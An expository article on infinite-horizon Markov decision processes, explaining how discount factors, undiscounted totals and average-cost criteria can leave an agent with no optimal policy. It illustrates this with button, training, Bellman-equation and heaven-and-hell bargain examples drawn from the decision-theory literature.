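# Discount rates and the absence of an optimal policy in infinite-horizon reward maximisation

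## Rewards, policies and discounting

In an infinite-horizon decision problem, an agent repeatedly acts and receives rewards, with no last step. The best plan, if there is one, depends on how the agent adds up rewards that arrive at different times. Most mathematicians, economists and computer scientists who study these problems give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, which is called discounting. An agent that does not discount counts a reward a million steps away as much as the same reward now. In some problems this leaves the agent with no best plan, because for every plan there is a better one.

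### Agents, states and policies

The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks one of the actions available there, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Higher rewards are better, and a negative reward is a loss. The action also affects which state comes next.

Suppose someone cycles to work and decides every Sunday whether to ride the bicycle in the coming week or take it to a workshop. The bicycle is either sound or worn. A week of riding is worth 3 units on a sound bicycle and 1 unit on a worn one. Each week of riding a sound bicycle has a one-in-four chance of leaving it worn, and it stays worn until the owner takes it to the workshop. The owner walks to work that week, which is worth 0, and the bicycle is sound again afterwards.

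This story is a Markov decision process (MDP), named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In an MDP, the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Once we know the bicycle is worn, how and when it became worn make no difference to what happens next. *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, uses the same kind of model for a country whose technological level is high, medium or low, worth 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year respectively. Each year the government chooses to invest 2 billion, 1 billion or half a billion dollars. Investing 2 billion is certain to keep a high level high, and gives a country at the low level a 60% chance of rising to medium.

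A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does at every step, given what has happened so far. The Cambridge chapter calls this a "strategy" and defines it as a mapping from every possible history (the states visited and the actions taken) to a choice of action, which may be random. The rule has to cover situations that may never come up. "Ride while the bicycle is sound, go to the workshop when it is worn" is a policy that depends only on the present state. "Ride for ten weeks whatever happens, then go to the workshop, then ride for ever" is also a policy, but it depends on how many weeks have passed. Because most problems involve chance, the value of a policy is an expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

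The horizon is the number of steps. If the cyclist is moving abroad in twelve weeks and leaving the bicycle behind, the horizon is twelve. If there is no last week, the horizon is infinite. Few people think that any real process runs for ever. Modellers mostly use an infinite horizon for convenience, when nobody can name the last step in advance. Inventing a last step could distort the model, because what is best can change as the last step approaches.

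### What a discount factor does

To discount is to multiply a reward's weight by a fixed number for each step of delay. That number is the discount factor, written γ (the Greek letter gamma), and it lies between 0 and 1. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ at the next step, r₂ at the one after, and so on, then the discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward k steps away therefore has weight γᵏ. Values of γ that look much alike can treat the distant future very differently:

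| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Sum of one unit at every step, for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 100 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

A reward 100 steps away must be nearly 38,000 times as large as an immediate reward to have the same discounted value when γ = 0.9, but only about 2.7 times as large when γ = 0.99.

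*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes two cases in which the problem itself supplies the discount factor γ. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn policies from the rewards they receive.) In the first case, γ represents the value of time, as with money that could earn interest in the meantime. The matching interest rate is (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 11% a step for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99. In the second case, the process may stop at any moment for reasons outside the agent's control, such as someone switching the robot off or the engine failing. If the chance of stopping is 1 − γ at every step, the expected undiscounted total reward up to the stop equals the discounted sum over an endless future. An agent with γ = 0.99 then has a 1% chance of being stopped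 at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

The size of γ can decide which policy is best, even in the same environment. In one of the examples in *Markov Decision Problems*, an agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 5 and leaves the state unchanged, or a risky one, which gives 10 now and 10 at the next step. After the second reward of 10, the agent has a one in ten chance of returning to where it started. Otherwise it enters a state that gives −100 at every step forever. From the chapter's formula, always taking the risky action is better when γ is below about 0.22, and always taking the safe action is better when γ is above that, because a higher γ gives more weight to the later losses.

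"No discounting", "no discount rate" and "a discount rate of zero" all mean γ = 1. The rate in these phrases can be read as the interest rate above, which is zero exactly when γ is 1. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (1990) likewise calls a problem undiscounted if its discount factor equals 1. But usage varies. A few writers call γ itself the "discount rate", so for them a discount rate of zero describes an agent that cares only about the present. *Markov Decision Problems* uses a "discount factor" λ that equals 1 − γ, so only the first day matters when λ = 1.

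### Why the plain sum can fail

When γ = 1, the discounted sum is a plain sum, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ and so on. This sum is finite over a fixed number of steps, but over an infinite horizon it may diverge, meaning the running total never approaches a finite number.

Suppose one policy earns one unit at every step and another earns two. After n steps the first has earned n units and the second 2n, so the second is plainly better, with a lead that grows at every step. But both totals grow without bound, so both sums are infinite, and an agent that looks only at the sums has no reason to prefer two units to one. Dewanto and Gallagher treat an infinite limit as one that does not exist, and allow no comparison between two infinite values or between an infinite value and a finite one.

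A sum of rewards can diverge without going to infinity. If the rewards are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so it never converges.

Discounting removes both problems if the rewards are bounded. At γ = 0.9, the policy that earns one unit per step has a value of 10 and the policy that earns two has a value of 20. At γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 200. In general, if every reward has absolute value at most M, every discounted sum has absolute value at most M/(1 − γ).

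Without discounting, an agent can still sometimes give every policy a finite value. If the rewards stop at some point, because the game is over or the agent is out of the maze, the sum has only finitely many nonzero terms. Even an endless run of positive rewards can have a finite total if they shrink fast enough. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to exactly 1. But even when every policy has a finite value, there may be no highest value.

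### Highest values and values that nothing reaches

An agent with infinitely many policies to choose from may have no best one. For example, if policy number n is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the first policy is worth 1/2, the second 3/4, the third 7/8, and so on. The values get as close to 1 as one likes but never reach it. None of them is the maximum, because the next policy on the list is always worth more.

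The supremum of the values is 1, the least number that no policy's value exceeds. No value exceeds 5 either, but 5 is not the least such number. Any number below 1 is exceeded by some policy's value; policy 10, for example, is already worth more than 0.999. A maximum, where there is one, is always the supremum, but the list shows that values can have a supremum without having a maximum. The supremum can also be infinite, as it would be if the policies were worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, because no finite number would bound their values.

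An optimal policy is at least as good as every other available policy under the agent's criterion, meaning its method of valuing policies. Where the value depends on the starting state, Dewanto and Gallagher require the policy to do at least as well as the others from every state. Several policies may tie as optimal. If the criterion gives each policy a number, a policy is optimal if its value equals the supremum of the available policies' values, and if no policy reaches the supremum, there is no optimal policy. The agent in the example has no optimal policy even though it knows the exact value of every policy on its list, so the cause is not ignorance or a lack of computing power.

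The agent can come close, however. For a small positive number ε (epsilon), a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of a finite supremum. Policy 7 is within 0.01 of the supremum, since it is worth 127/128, or about 0.992. Policy 10 is the first within 0.001. However small ε is, some policy on the list is ε-optimal. The same is true of any problem with a finite supremum, because if no policy came within ε of it, a smaller number would also be an upper bound on the values, and the supremum would not be the least upper bound. The definition doesn't help when the supremum is infinite, because any policy with a finite value falls infinitely far short.

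### Working backwards from the last step

A problem with a last step and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy. For a total reward over T steps, according to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, there is an optimal policy that chooses an action at each step based on the current state, without randomising. If there are infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, an agent that must name a number below 1, and receives that number as its reward, has no best choice even though it chooses only once.

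Backward induction finds the optimal policy by starting at the last step and working towards the first. In the final week before the move, a worn bicycle is worth 1 if ridden and 0 at the workshop, so the cyclist should ride it. A sound bicycle is worth 3.

With two weeks left and a worn bicycle, riding brings 1 now and 1 in the final week, for a total of 2. The workshop brings 0 now and 3 in the final week, so it is better. With two weeks left and a sound bicycle, riding brings 3 now, followed by a three-in-four chance of 3 and a one-in-four chance of 1, for an expected total of 5.5. With three weeks left, a worn bicycle is worth 1 + 3 = 4 if ridden and 0 + 5.5 = 5.5 if repaired. For any finite number of weeks, the best policy is to repair a worn bicycle in every week except the last. At each stage the cyclist compares only two actions, because the value of the later weeks has already been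 calculated for each state.

*Markov Decision Problems* gives a starker example. At each stage the agent can collect 5, or it can take a single payment of 10, after which it receives 2 at every later stage. With one stage left, taking the 10 is better. With two left, taking it immediately yields 10 + 2 = 12, while waiting a stage yields 5 + 10 = 15. So the optimal policy over T stages is to collect 5 until the final stage and take the 10 there, for an average of 5 + 5/T per stage.

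Without a last stage, there is no right time to take the 10, because whenever the agent takes it, it gives up 3 units at every stage from then on. Backward induction no longer works either, since an endless problem has no last step to start from. Such a problem may still have an optimal policy, and with finitely many states and actions any γ below 1 guarantees one, but its existence has to be proved another way. At γ = 1 there may be no optimal policy.

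## How an undiscounted agent comes to have no optimal policy

An agent that does not discount future rewards has a button it can press only once. Pressing it at step t gives a reward of t units and ends the problem, while waiting gives none.

Pressing at step 10 gives a reward of 10, and pressing at step 11 gives 11. Pressing one step later always gives 1 more, so no pressing time is best. The only alternative is never to press, which gives 0 and is worse than pressing at any step. Problems of this kind are often called procrastination paradoxes.

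As the agent repeatedly puts off the press by one more step, its policy approaches a limit, which is never pressing. "Press at step 100" prescribes the same actions as "never press" for the first 99 steps, and "press at step 1,000,000" does so for the first 999,999. The reward therefore rises as the policy gets closer to never pressing, but never pressing earns no reward.

At each step the agent can either press or wait, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing the step t at which to press, and there is no largest t.

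### Bounded payments, costs and coins

The agent would still have no optimal policy if the rewards were bounded instead of growing without limit. For example, pressing at step t could give a reward of 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, so that the pressing times have the same values as the policies on the earlier list that had no maximum. Waiting one more step before pressing still always increases the reward, though by less and less, and never pressing still earns 0. With bounded rewards, however, the agent can get within any ε > 0 of the supremum, 1.

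In both versions, the values increase along the list of policies, but the limit policy has value 0. The problem lacks continuity at infinity, the property that two policies have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough.

An agent can still earn reward when no policy is optimal. If it picks step 20 at the start and sticks to it, it earns more than 0.999999 from the bounded button. But an agent earns nothing if it decides afresh at each step by comparing the reward for pressing now with the supremum of what it could still get by waiting. At step t, pressing yields 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. The supremum after waiting is 1, which is larger at every step, so this agent never presses.

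An undiscounted agent that keeps waiting for a larger reward can end up with less than zero. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit each step it waits, and pressing a button at step t gives it 3t units. An agent that presses at step t has waited t − 1 times, so its total is 3t − (t − 1), or 2t + 1. Pressing later is therefore always better, but an agent that never presses loses 1 unit at every step, and its total goes to minus infinity. At step 101, for example, it has lost 100 units and could gain 303 by pressing.

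The same problem can arise in a process that is certain to end. Consider a gambler who starts with 1 unit and may flip a fair coin as often as she likes. Heads triples her winnings, and tails takes everything and ends the game. If she plans to stop after n heads in a row, she has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of leaving with 3ⁿ units, so her expected winnings are (3/2)ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about 57.7 units, from a 1 in 1,024 chance of 59,049. Planning one more flip always raises her expected winnings by half. But if she plans never to stop, tails is certain to come up eventually and she leaves with nothing.

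With the bounded button, choosing the pressing time at random does not give the agent an optimal policy. The expected reward is an average of numbers that are all below 1, so it is also below 1, and some later fixed pressing time beats it. With the unbounded button, a random pressing time can have infinite expected reward. Suppose the agent presses at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward, so the total is infinite and no policy has a higher one. Pressing one step later than the random draw prescribes would always earn 1 unit more, but the expected reward of that policy is also infinite, so expected value does not distinguish between the two.

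### Training before playing

The button gives a reward only once, but in many problems the agent chooses how long to spend on one option before switching to another that gives a reward at every step from then on. Suppose an agent can train or play. Each step of training earns nothing but adds 1 to the reward for every later step of play. Once the agent starts to play, it cannot return to training. If it trains for n steps and then plays, it earns n units at every step of play.

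The undiscounted total is infinite for any n from 1 upwards, so the agent cannot use the totals to decide how long to train. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) describes infinite totals as typical at γ = 1. We can still compare two policies by their running totals after T steps. An agent that trains for n steps has by then played for T − n steps and earned n(T − n).

| Steps of training | Total after 7 steps | After 8 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
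|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 51 | 291 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 64 | 384 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training for 4 steps draws level with training for 3 after 7 steps, and is ahead from then on. The same happens for any n. Subtracting one running total from the other gives

(n + 1)(T − n − 1) − n(T − n) = T − 2n − 1,

which is positive once T exceeds 2n + 1. The extra step of training costs the agent one step of play, worth n units. It then brings in 1 additional unit per step, so it takes n steps to pay for itself. After that the lead grows by 1 at every step, without end.

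Training for 4 steps eventually earns more than training for 3, 5 more than 4, and 1,001 more than 1,000, though in the last case the agent is not ahead until step 2,002. No amount of training is best, and training for ever earns 0, the same as never training and playing at a reward of 0. Bargains that exchange days in Hell for a greater number of days in Heaven have a similar structure.

If the number of steps were finite, the agent would have an optimal policy. Over T steps the total reward n(T − n) is highest when n is half of T, so an agent with 100 steps should train for 50 and one with 1,000 steps should train for 500. The best time to stop training gets later as the horizon grows. An agent that tried to solve the infinite problem by solving longer and longer finite ones, and then following the policy their solutions approach, would train for ever.

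### When a best policy exists and step-by-step reasoning misses it

An agent can also earn nothing in a problem that has an optimal policy. Suppose that at each step it can either wait, which gives no reward and changes nothing, or take 1 unit of reward, which ends the problem. If it waits forever, it earns nothing. The value of the position, meaning the supremum of what the agent can get from it, is 1, and taking the unit at any step achieves this because the agent does not discount.

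The usual way to find an optimal policy in an endless problem is through the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. It equates the value of a state with the highest figure that any action offers there, counting the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Here, if V is the value of the position, waiting offers 0 + V and taking the unit offers 1, so the equation is

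V = max(V, 1).

With V = 1, waiting and taking both have value 1. An agent that checks at each step whether its action attains the maximum will find that waiting does. It can therefore wait forever and pass the check at every step, but it then earns 0.

Unlike in the button example, where no optimal policy exists for any method of reasoning to find, the agent here has one available at every moment but may never carry it out. Each single wait is harmless, because the agent can still collect the whole unit of reward later. Only waiting forever is a mistake, and the agent never considers that possibility when it looks one step ahead.

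The equation also does not determine the value, since any V of at least 1 satisfies it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation would be V = max(0.9V, 1), whose only solution is V = 1. Waiting would then be worth 0.9, so the check would rule it out.

Value iteration, a standard way of calculating values, has a related problem. It starts from a guess at the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats the calculation with the results. In the free-waiting problem, a first guess of 0 gives the correct value of 1 after one step, but a first guess of 5 stays at 5 forever.

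Value iteration can also fail when it starts from a guess of 0. Suppose the agent may either wait, which earns and loses nothing, or borrow 2 units, and that a borrower must repay 1 unit at the next step, after which the problem ends. Borrowing nets 1 unit, so the position is worth 1. But value iteration from 0 gives 2 in every round, because round n calculates the best total over n steps, and an agent with n steps left can wait until the last one to borrow, when there is no time to repay. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration*, points out that convergence from 0 can fail in this way even with finitely many states and actions. Yu adds that finding an optimal or nearly optimal policy for an undiscounted total may be difficult even when the correct values are known.

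An example in Piunovskiy's *When Bellman's Principle Fails* (2009) shows that the Bellman equation can fail to single out the optimal policy even when the agent makes only one decision. The agent first loses x units, where x is a random whole number with probability proportional to 1/x². It can then cancel the loss exactly, or accept a gamble with a three-in-four chance of winning 2x and a one-in-four chance of losing another 2x. For each x, both choices have an expected total of 0, so both satisfy the equation. But over all values of x, the gamble has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, which Piunovskiy's convention counts as an infinite loss, so cancelling is the better policy. The equation fails here because of infinite expectations, whereas in the free-waiting problem every number is finite and small, and the agent loses out only because it never stops waiting.

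### Preserving value and collecting it

An optimal policy must preserve the value of the position at every step (such a policy is called "thrifty" or "conserving"), and it must also eventually collect that value (such a policy is called "equalizing"). Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, a survey of undiscounted and discounted totals, credits Dubins and Savage, and also Hordijk, with showing that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for optimality.

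The argument is short when the values are finite. Suppose a policy takes only actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation, computed with the correct values. Then after any number of steps n,

value at the start = expected rewards so far + expected value of the state at step n.

The agent has lost no value, but it may not have collected all of it yet. If the last term shrinks to 0 as n grows, the rewards collected must approach the full value at the start, and the policy is optimal. If that term stays above 0, the agent falls short by the amount that always remains uncollected. In the free-waiting problem, an agent that always waits satisfies the equation exactly, but after a million steps it has collected 0 and still has a position worth 1.

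The two conditions also explain why the bounded button has no optimal policy. The agent's position is worth 1 at every step before the press, because the agent can still get a reward as close to 1 as it likes. Pressing at step t permanently gives up (1/2)ᵗ of that value. Only waiting preserves the full value, but an agent that always waits gets no reward.

| Problem and policy | Preserves the value at each step? | Collects it in the end? | Earns |
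|---|---|---|---|
| Free waiting, wait for ever | yes | no | 0 |
| Free waiting, take the unit | yes | yes | 1 |
| Bounded button, never press | yes | no | 0 |
| Bounded button, press at step t | no | yes | 1 − (1/2)ᵗ |

In the free-waiting problem, the agent can satisfy both conditions, so it can find an optimal policy by checking both. No policy for the bounded button satisfies both, so none is optimal. The equation above divides a finite value between the past and the future, so it does not apply to the unbounded button or the training problem, where the value is infinite.

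*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies the conditions to the kind of problem its title describes. There, a policy is thrifty exactly when the value the agent can expect is a martingale, meaning that it stays level on average from one step to the next, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Thrift isn't enough to make a policy optimal, because this value can stay level on average even if the agent never collects it.

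### Problems with infinitely many states

Mathematicians worked out much of this theory in the 1960s, for MDPs with countably infinite state spaces. David Blackwell and Ralph Strauch obtained the first comprehensive results for discounted problems with bounded rewards, "positive" problems, in which no reward is below 0, and "negative" problems, in which no reward is above 0. Much of the work concerned stationary policies, in which the action depends only on the current state.

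According to Feinberg, a stationary policy can come within any ε of the supremum in discounted problems. In positive problems, stationary policies also have the same supremum as all policies from a given starting state, but there may be no single stationary policy that is within ε of the supremum from every starting state. Donald Ornstein proved that for any fraction below 1, such as 99%, some stationary policy achieves at least that fraction of the value from every state.

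In negative problems a stationary policy can be far worse than one that changes over time. Suppose an agent must pay a toll at every step and can choose 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it pays the same toll each time, however small, the total is infinite. If it pays 1/2048 first and halves the toll at every step, the total is 1/1024. Starting with a smaller toll would reduce the total further, but no policy can bring it to zero, so again there is no optimal policy.

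Totals are often infinite, so researchers also studied the long-run average per step, which is finite if rewards or costs are bounded. Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, considered bounded costs and finitely many actions in each state. Under those conditions, a discounting agent always has an optimal stationary policy. Derman asked whether the same is true of an agent that minimises its average cost.

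An example that Derman credits to Ashok Maitra, which is close to the training problem, shows how an undiscounted agent can have no optimal policy. The agent starts at state 0 of an endless line of states. From state i it can move on to state i + 1 or step aside into a resting place, and either move costs 1. In the resting place next to state i, it incurs a cost of (1/2)ⁱ at every step for ever. An agent that steps aside at state 10 has a long-run average cost of 1/1024, because the effect of its early costs on the average shrinks to 0 as the number of steps grows. Stepping aside one state later always halves the average cost, but an agent that never steps aside incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

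Policies can bring the average cost as close to 0 as we like, but none achieves 0. Randomising does not help, because a policy with any chance of stepping aside has a positive expected average cost, and a policy with no chance of stepping aside has an average cost of 1. If we replace each cost with a reward of 1 minus that cost, the agent on the line is in effect training, and its resting place is a game worth 1 − (1/2)ⁱ per step.

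In *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, Ross considers an agent that can stay at state i at a cost of 1/(i + 1) per step, or move up to i + 1 at a cost of 1. It can resume climbing at any time. Its long-run average cost is positive if it eventually stays at one state forever, and 1 if it climbs without pausing. But if it stays i times at each state i before moving up, its average cost falls towards 0. By the time it reaches state 100, it has taken 5,050 steps at a total cost of just under 195, an average of less than 0.04. Since no cost is negative, a long-run average of 0 is optimal.

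The agent in Maitra's example has no optimal policy because stepping aside is final. Ross's agent can stay at a low cost for a while and then move on to lower ones, with the high-cost moves taking up a shrinking share of its time. Ross shows that it can also achieve an average of 0 without counting how long it has stayed, by randomising: it stays at state i with probability i/(i + 1) and moves up otherwise.

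Derman had left open whether a stationary policy, randomised if necessary, could always match the best non-stationary policy. Ross answers with another example. The agent receives a reward of −1 whenever it is at state 0 and nothing anywhere else, so it does better the longer it stays away from 0. Each time it climbs, it is equally likely to go up one state or fall back to 0. At any state i above 0 it can instead stop climbing, and from then on its chance of falling back to 0 is (1/2)ⁱ per step.

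Sheltering at state 1 brings the agent back to 0 every 2 steps on average, for an average cost of 1/2. Sheltering at state 2 gives 0.4, and at state 3 about 0.364. The average cost keeps falling towards 1/3 as the agent shelters at higher states, but never reaches it. An agent that climbs and never shelters has an average cost of 1/2, so no stationary policy is best. But the agent keeps returning to 0, so it can shelter at state 1 for a first stretch of time, at state 2 for a longer stretch, then at state 3, and so on. This policy has a long-run average cost of exactly 1/3, which Ross proves is the lowest possible.

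This problem therefore has an optimal policy, but the policy has to keep changing over time forever. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, published the same conclusion as an answer to Derman's question. Later writers sometimes mention their paper alongside proofs that there may be no optimal policy. For instance, Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms (1983), in *Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards*, cite it for "possible irregularities" directly after remarking that a policy with the best average need not exist. Maitra's example is the appropriate one for a case where no policy has the best average.

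### Why the training problem needs infinitely many states

None of these difficulties with the long-run average arises if the agent has finitely many states and actions. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024) report in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets* that an optimal policy exists when both sets are finite, and may not exist if either is infinite.

The training problem has infinitely many states, even though the agent is always either training or playing. In an MDP, the current state and action must determine the reward, and the reward for playing depends on how many steps the agent has trained. The state must therefore include that number, so an agent that has trained for 6 steps is in a different state from one that has trained for 7, and there is no limit to how long it can train. The button problem also has infinitely many states, because the button's reward depends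 on the step. The cyclist's problem was simpler, because a week of riding the worn bicycle was worth 1 unit however long it had been worn.

Finitely many states can record only a limited number of training steps, and this limit guarantees that a best policy exists. If training has no further effect after 10 steps, the best policy by the comparison of running totals is to train for exactly 10. Ten steps still beat 9 in the long run, but an eleventh gives up a step of play worth 10 units for no gain. The agent may have to wait a very long time to benefit from the best policy. If the limit is a million steps, the best policy is to train for a million, but it takes nearly two million steps to move ahead of a policy that trains for one step less.

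Free waiting needs no such record. The agent has a choice in only one state, yet it can wait forever and still satisfy the Bellman equation. Limiting the number of states guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but an agent that looks one step ahead may not follow it.

A problem with finitely many states can also lack an optimal policy. Feinberg and colleagues point to problems with a continuous range of actions, in which the costs don't depend on the action and the transition probabilities vary smoothly with it. Three states are enough for an example. At each step in the first state, the agent incurs a cost of 1 and chooses any number a between 0 and 1/2. It then has probability a of moving to a state where it stays for ever at no cost, and probability a² of moving to one where it stays for ever at a cost of 1 per step.

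If the agent keeps the dial at 0.1, its probability of ending up in the free state is about 91%. At 0.01 the probability is about 99%, and at 0.001 it is about 99.9%. A lower positive setting is always safer, but the agent has to wait longer to leave. At 0 the agent never leaves and receives a reward of −1 at every step.

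## Heaven-and-hell bargains and what they share with the undiscounted agent

Philosophers know the same difficulty from stories in which God or the devil offers someone a bargain that improves every day. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tells one in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* (2013). You die, and God offers you a deal. If you spend a day in Hell, you will get two days in Heaven and then the rest of eternity in Purgatory, which is exactly halfway between Heaven and Hell in value. At the end of that day, God offers you two more days in Heaven later if you spend another day in Hell now. God repeats the offer every day until you refuse it, and then never again.

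Count a day in Hell as −1, a day in Heaven as +1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. (Philosophers call such numbers utilities.) Someone who leaves after n days in Hell loses n units there and then gains 2n in Heaven, so the total is

−n + 2n = n.

Refusing at the start gives a total of 0, and leaving after 1,000 days gives 1,000. Each extra day before leaving adds 1, so there is no best day to leave. But someone who accepts every offer never gets to Heaven, so he loses 1 unit a day for ever and his total goes to minus infinity.

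The extra day takes a while to produce a net gain. From day 101 to day 300, a person who leaves after 101 days is 2 units behind one who leaves after 100. He draws level on day 302 and is 1 unit ahead from day 303 onwards, when both are in Purgatory and their totals no longer change.

The bargain is worth accepting only if Hell is less than twice as bad as Heaven is good. If a day in Hell were worth −3, each deal would lose 1 unit overall, and refusing the first offer would be the optimal policy.

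### The bargain as a Markov decision process

An undiscounted agent does not care when a reward arrives, so we can simplify the model by giving the reward for the whole stay in Heaven at once. The state is then the number of days served in Hell. In state n the agent can accept, which gives −1 and leads to state n + 1, or leave, which gives 2n and ends the problem. If the reward for Heaven arrives day by day instead, the model also needs states that record how many days of Heaven remain.

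The Bellman equation for this problem is

V(n) = max(2n, −1 + V(n + 1)),

and no finite values satisfy it. The agent could leave from state n + 1 with 2n + 2, so accepting in state n is worth at least 2n + 1, which is more than leaving. Accepting must therefore attain the maximum in every state, which means that V rises by exactly 1 with each day served. But V(n) must also be at least 2n, which rises by 2 a day and eventually overtakes it. In the free-waiting problem the equation had too many solutions. Here it has none, because the supremum is infinite in every state.

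In Armstrong's bargain, as in training before playing, the agent chooses how long to spend on one option before switching permanently to another. The two problems also behave the same way when time is limited. If the world ended after a fixed number of days, the best policy would be to spend the first third of them in Hell and the rest in Heaven. The agent would leave Hell after 100 days if the world lasted 300, and after 1,000 if it lasted 3,000.

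An agent that trains for ever earns nothing, which is no worse than if it had never trained, but an agent that accepts God's deal for ever does infinitely worse than if it had refused on the first day. After 1,000 days it has earned 2,000 days in Heaven and its running total is −1,000. The promised reward grows twice as fast as the loss, but the agent never receives it. The same thing happened with the button that subtracted 1 unit for each step of waiting.

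A commenter on Armstrong's post removes Hell from the story. God lets you cash in now or wait a day to have one more day in Heaven added to your account. This is the unbounded button again, and someone who waits for ever merely gets nothing. The commenter also suggests halving the added time at each step, so that the additions are 1 day, half a day, a quarter of a day and so on. The account then gets as close to 2 days as you like without reaching it, which makes this the bounded button with every reward doubled.

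### Donald Trump in Purgatory

The bargain is older than Armstrong's post. In Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), God makes nearly the same offer to Donald Trump, who accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. The paper traces the puzzle to Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), which answers the philosopher Warren Quinn's argument that standard theories of rationality can lead people to torture themselves in a completely foreseeable way.

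According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The calculation in favour of one more day compares leaving tomorrow with leaving today, so it does not apply if he will not leave tomorrow either. If he will accept every later offer, accepting today's brings him Hell for ever, and he should refuse it. So Armstrong's remark that staying in Hell always dominates leaving is true of complete plans, since leaving after n + 1 days beats leaving after n, but whether Donald should stay on a given day depends on what he will do afterwards.

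Arntzenius and colleagues also point out that their story leaves out whether God returns with another offer after Donald declines one. If God came back at the end of every stay in Heaven, Donald could alternate one day in Hell with two in Heaven for ever. He would gain 1 unit every three days, and his running total would never fall below −1 and would grow without limit. No policy has a higher total, so he would have an optimal policy, much as Ross's agent did once it could resume climbing. In Armstrong's version refusal is final, which rules this out.

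Thinking ahead does not always remove the temptation. In a harder puzzle from the same paper, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 37, because one piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she loses the Garden.

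Suppose the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, the same as for the bounded button, but taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

Eve faces this problem even if she chooses all her pieces at once. If there were finitely many pieces and no threat of expulsion, there would be a best selection. It would include every piece that is better to take whatever else she takes, since adding a missing one would improve it. This argument depends on there being a best selection, and with infinitely many pieces there may not be one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require taking the dominant option in each separate choice.

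### The devil's offer

Edward Gracely published another related puzzle in the journal *Analysis* in 1988, and Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells it. Ms C dies and goes to Hell, where the devil lets her play a game of chance once. If she plays today, her chance of winning is 1/2. Tomorrow it will be 2/3, the day after that 3/4, and so on. If she wins, she goes to Heaven, and if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever.

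If Ms C stops waiting on day t, her chance of reaching Heaven is t/(t + 1), which is about 0.99727 on day 365. Waiting one more day then adds only about 0.000007. But Heaven lasts for ever, and 0.000007 times infinity is infinity, whereas another day of torment is only a finite loss. By this reasoning she should always wait, so she never leaves Hell.

Multiplying the chances by infinity is a poor way to compare them, because half of infinity is also infinite, so a chance of 1/2 would be worth as much as a chance of 0.99727. If Hell for ever counts as minus infinity, the problem is even worse, because whenever Ms C plays, she has some chance of each infinite outcome and her expected total is undefined.

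Running totals give a clearer answer. Take +1 for a day in Heaven and −1 for a day in Hell, and compare playing on day t with playing on day t + 1. By waiting, Ms C spends day t in Hell for certain instead of having a t/(t + 1) chance of Heaven, so she loses 2t/(t + 1) units on average. From then on, her chance of being in Heaven is higher by 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), and each day there instead of in Hell is worth 2 units. The number of days she needs to recover the loss is

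2t/(t + 1) ÷ 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)) = t(t + 2).

This is 3 days on the first day and 133,955 days, or about 367 years, on day 365. An undiscounted agent accepts even that delay because the expected gain continues forever afterwards. Playing later is therefore always better in the long run, but never playing loses 1 unit every day, which is worse than playing on the first day.

*Gambling with the devil* (Bertram, 2003) describes a version with coins. The devil tosses one coin on the first day, two on the second and three on the third, and a single head frees you. The chance of escape on day t is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the same as the reward from the bounded button. The odds improve much faster than in Gracely's version. By day 20 the chance of failure is below one in a million, and Ms C would have to wait more than 2,700 years for the same odds. There is still no best day, although on day 20 the benefit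 of waiting one more day takes about 5,700 years to make up for that day.

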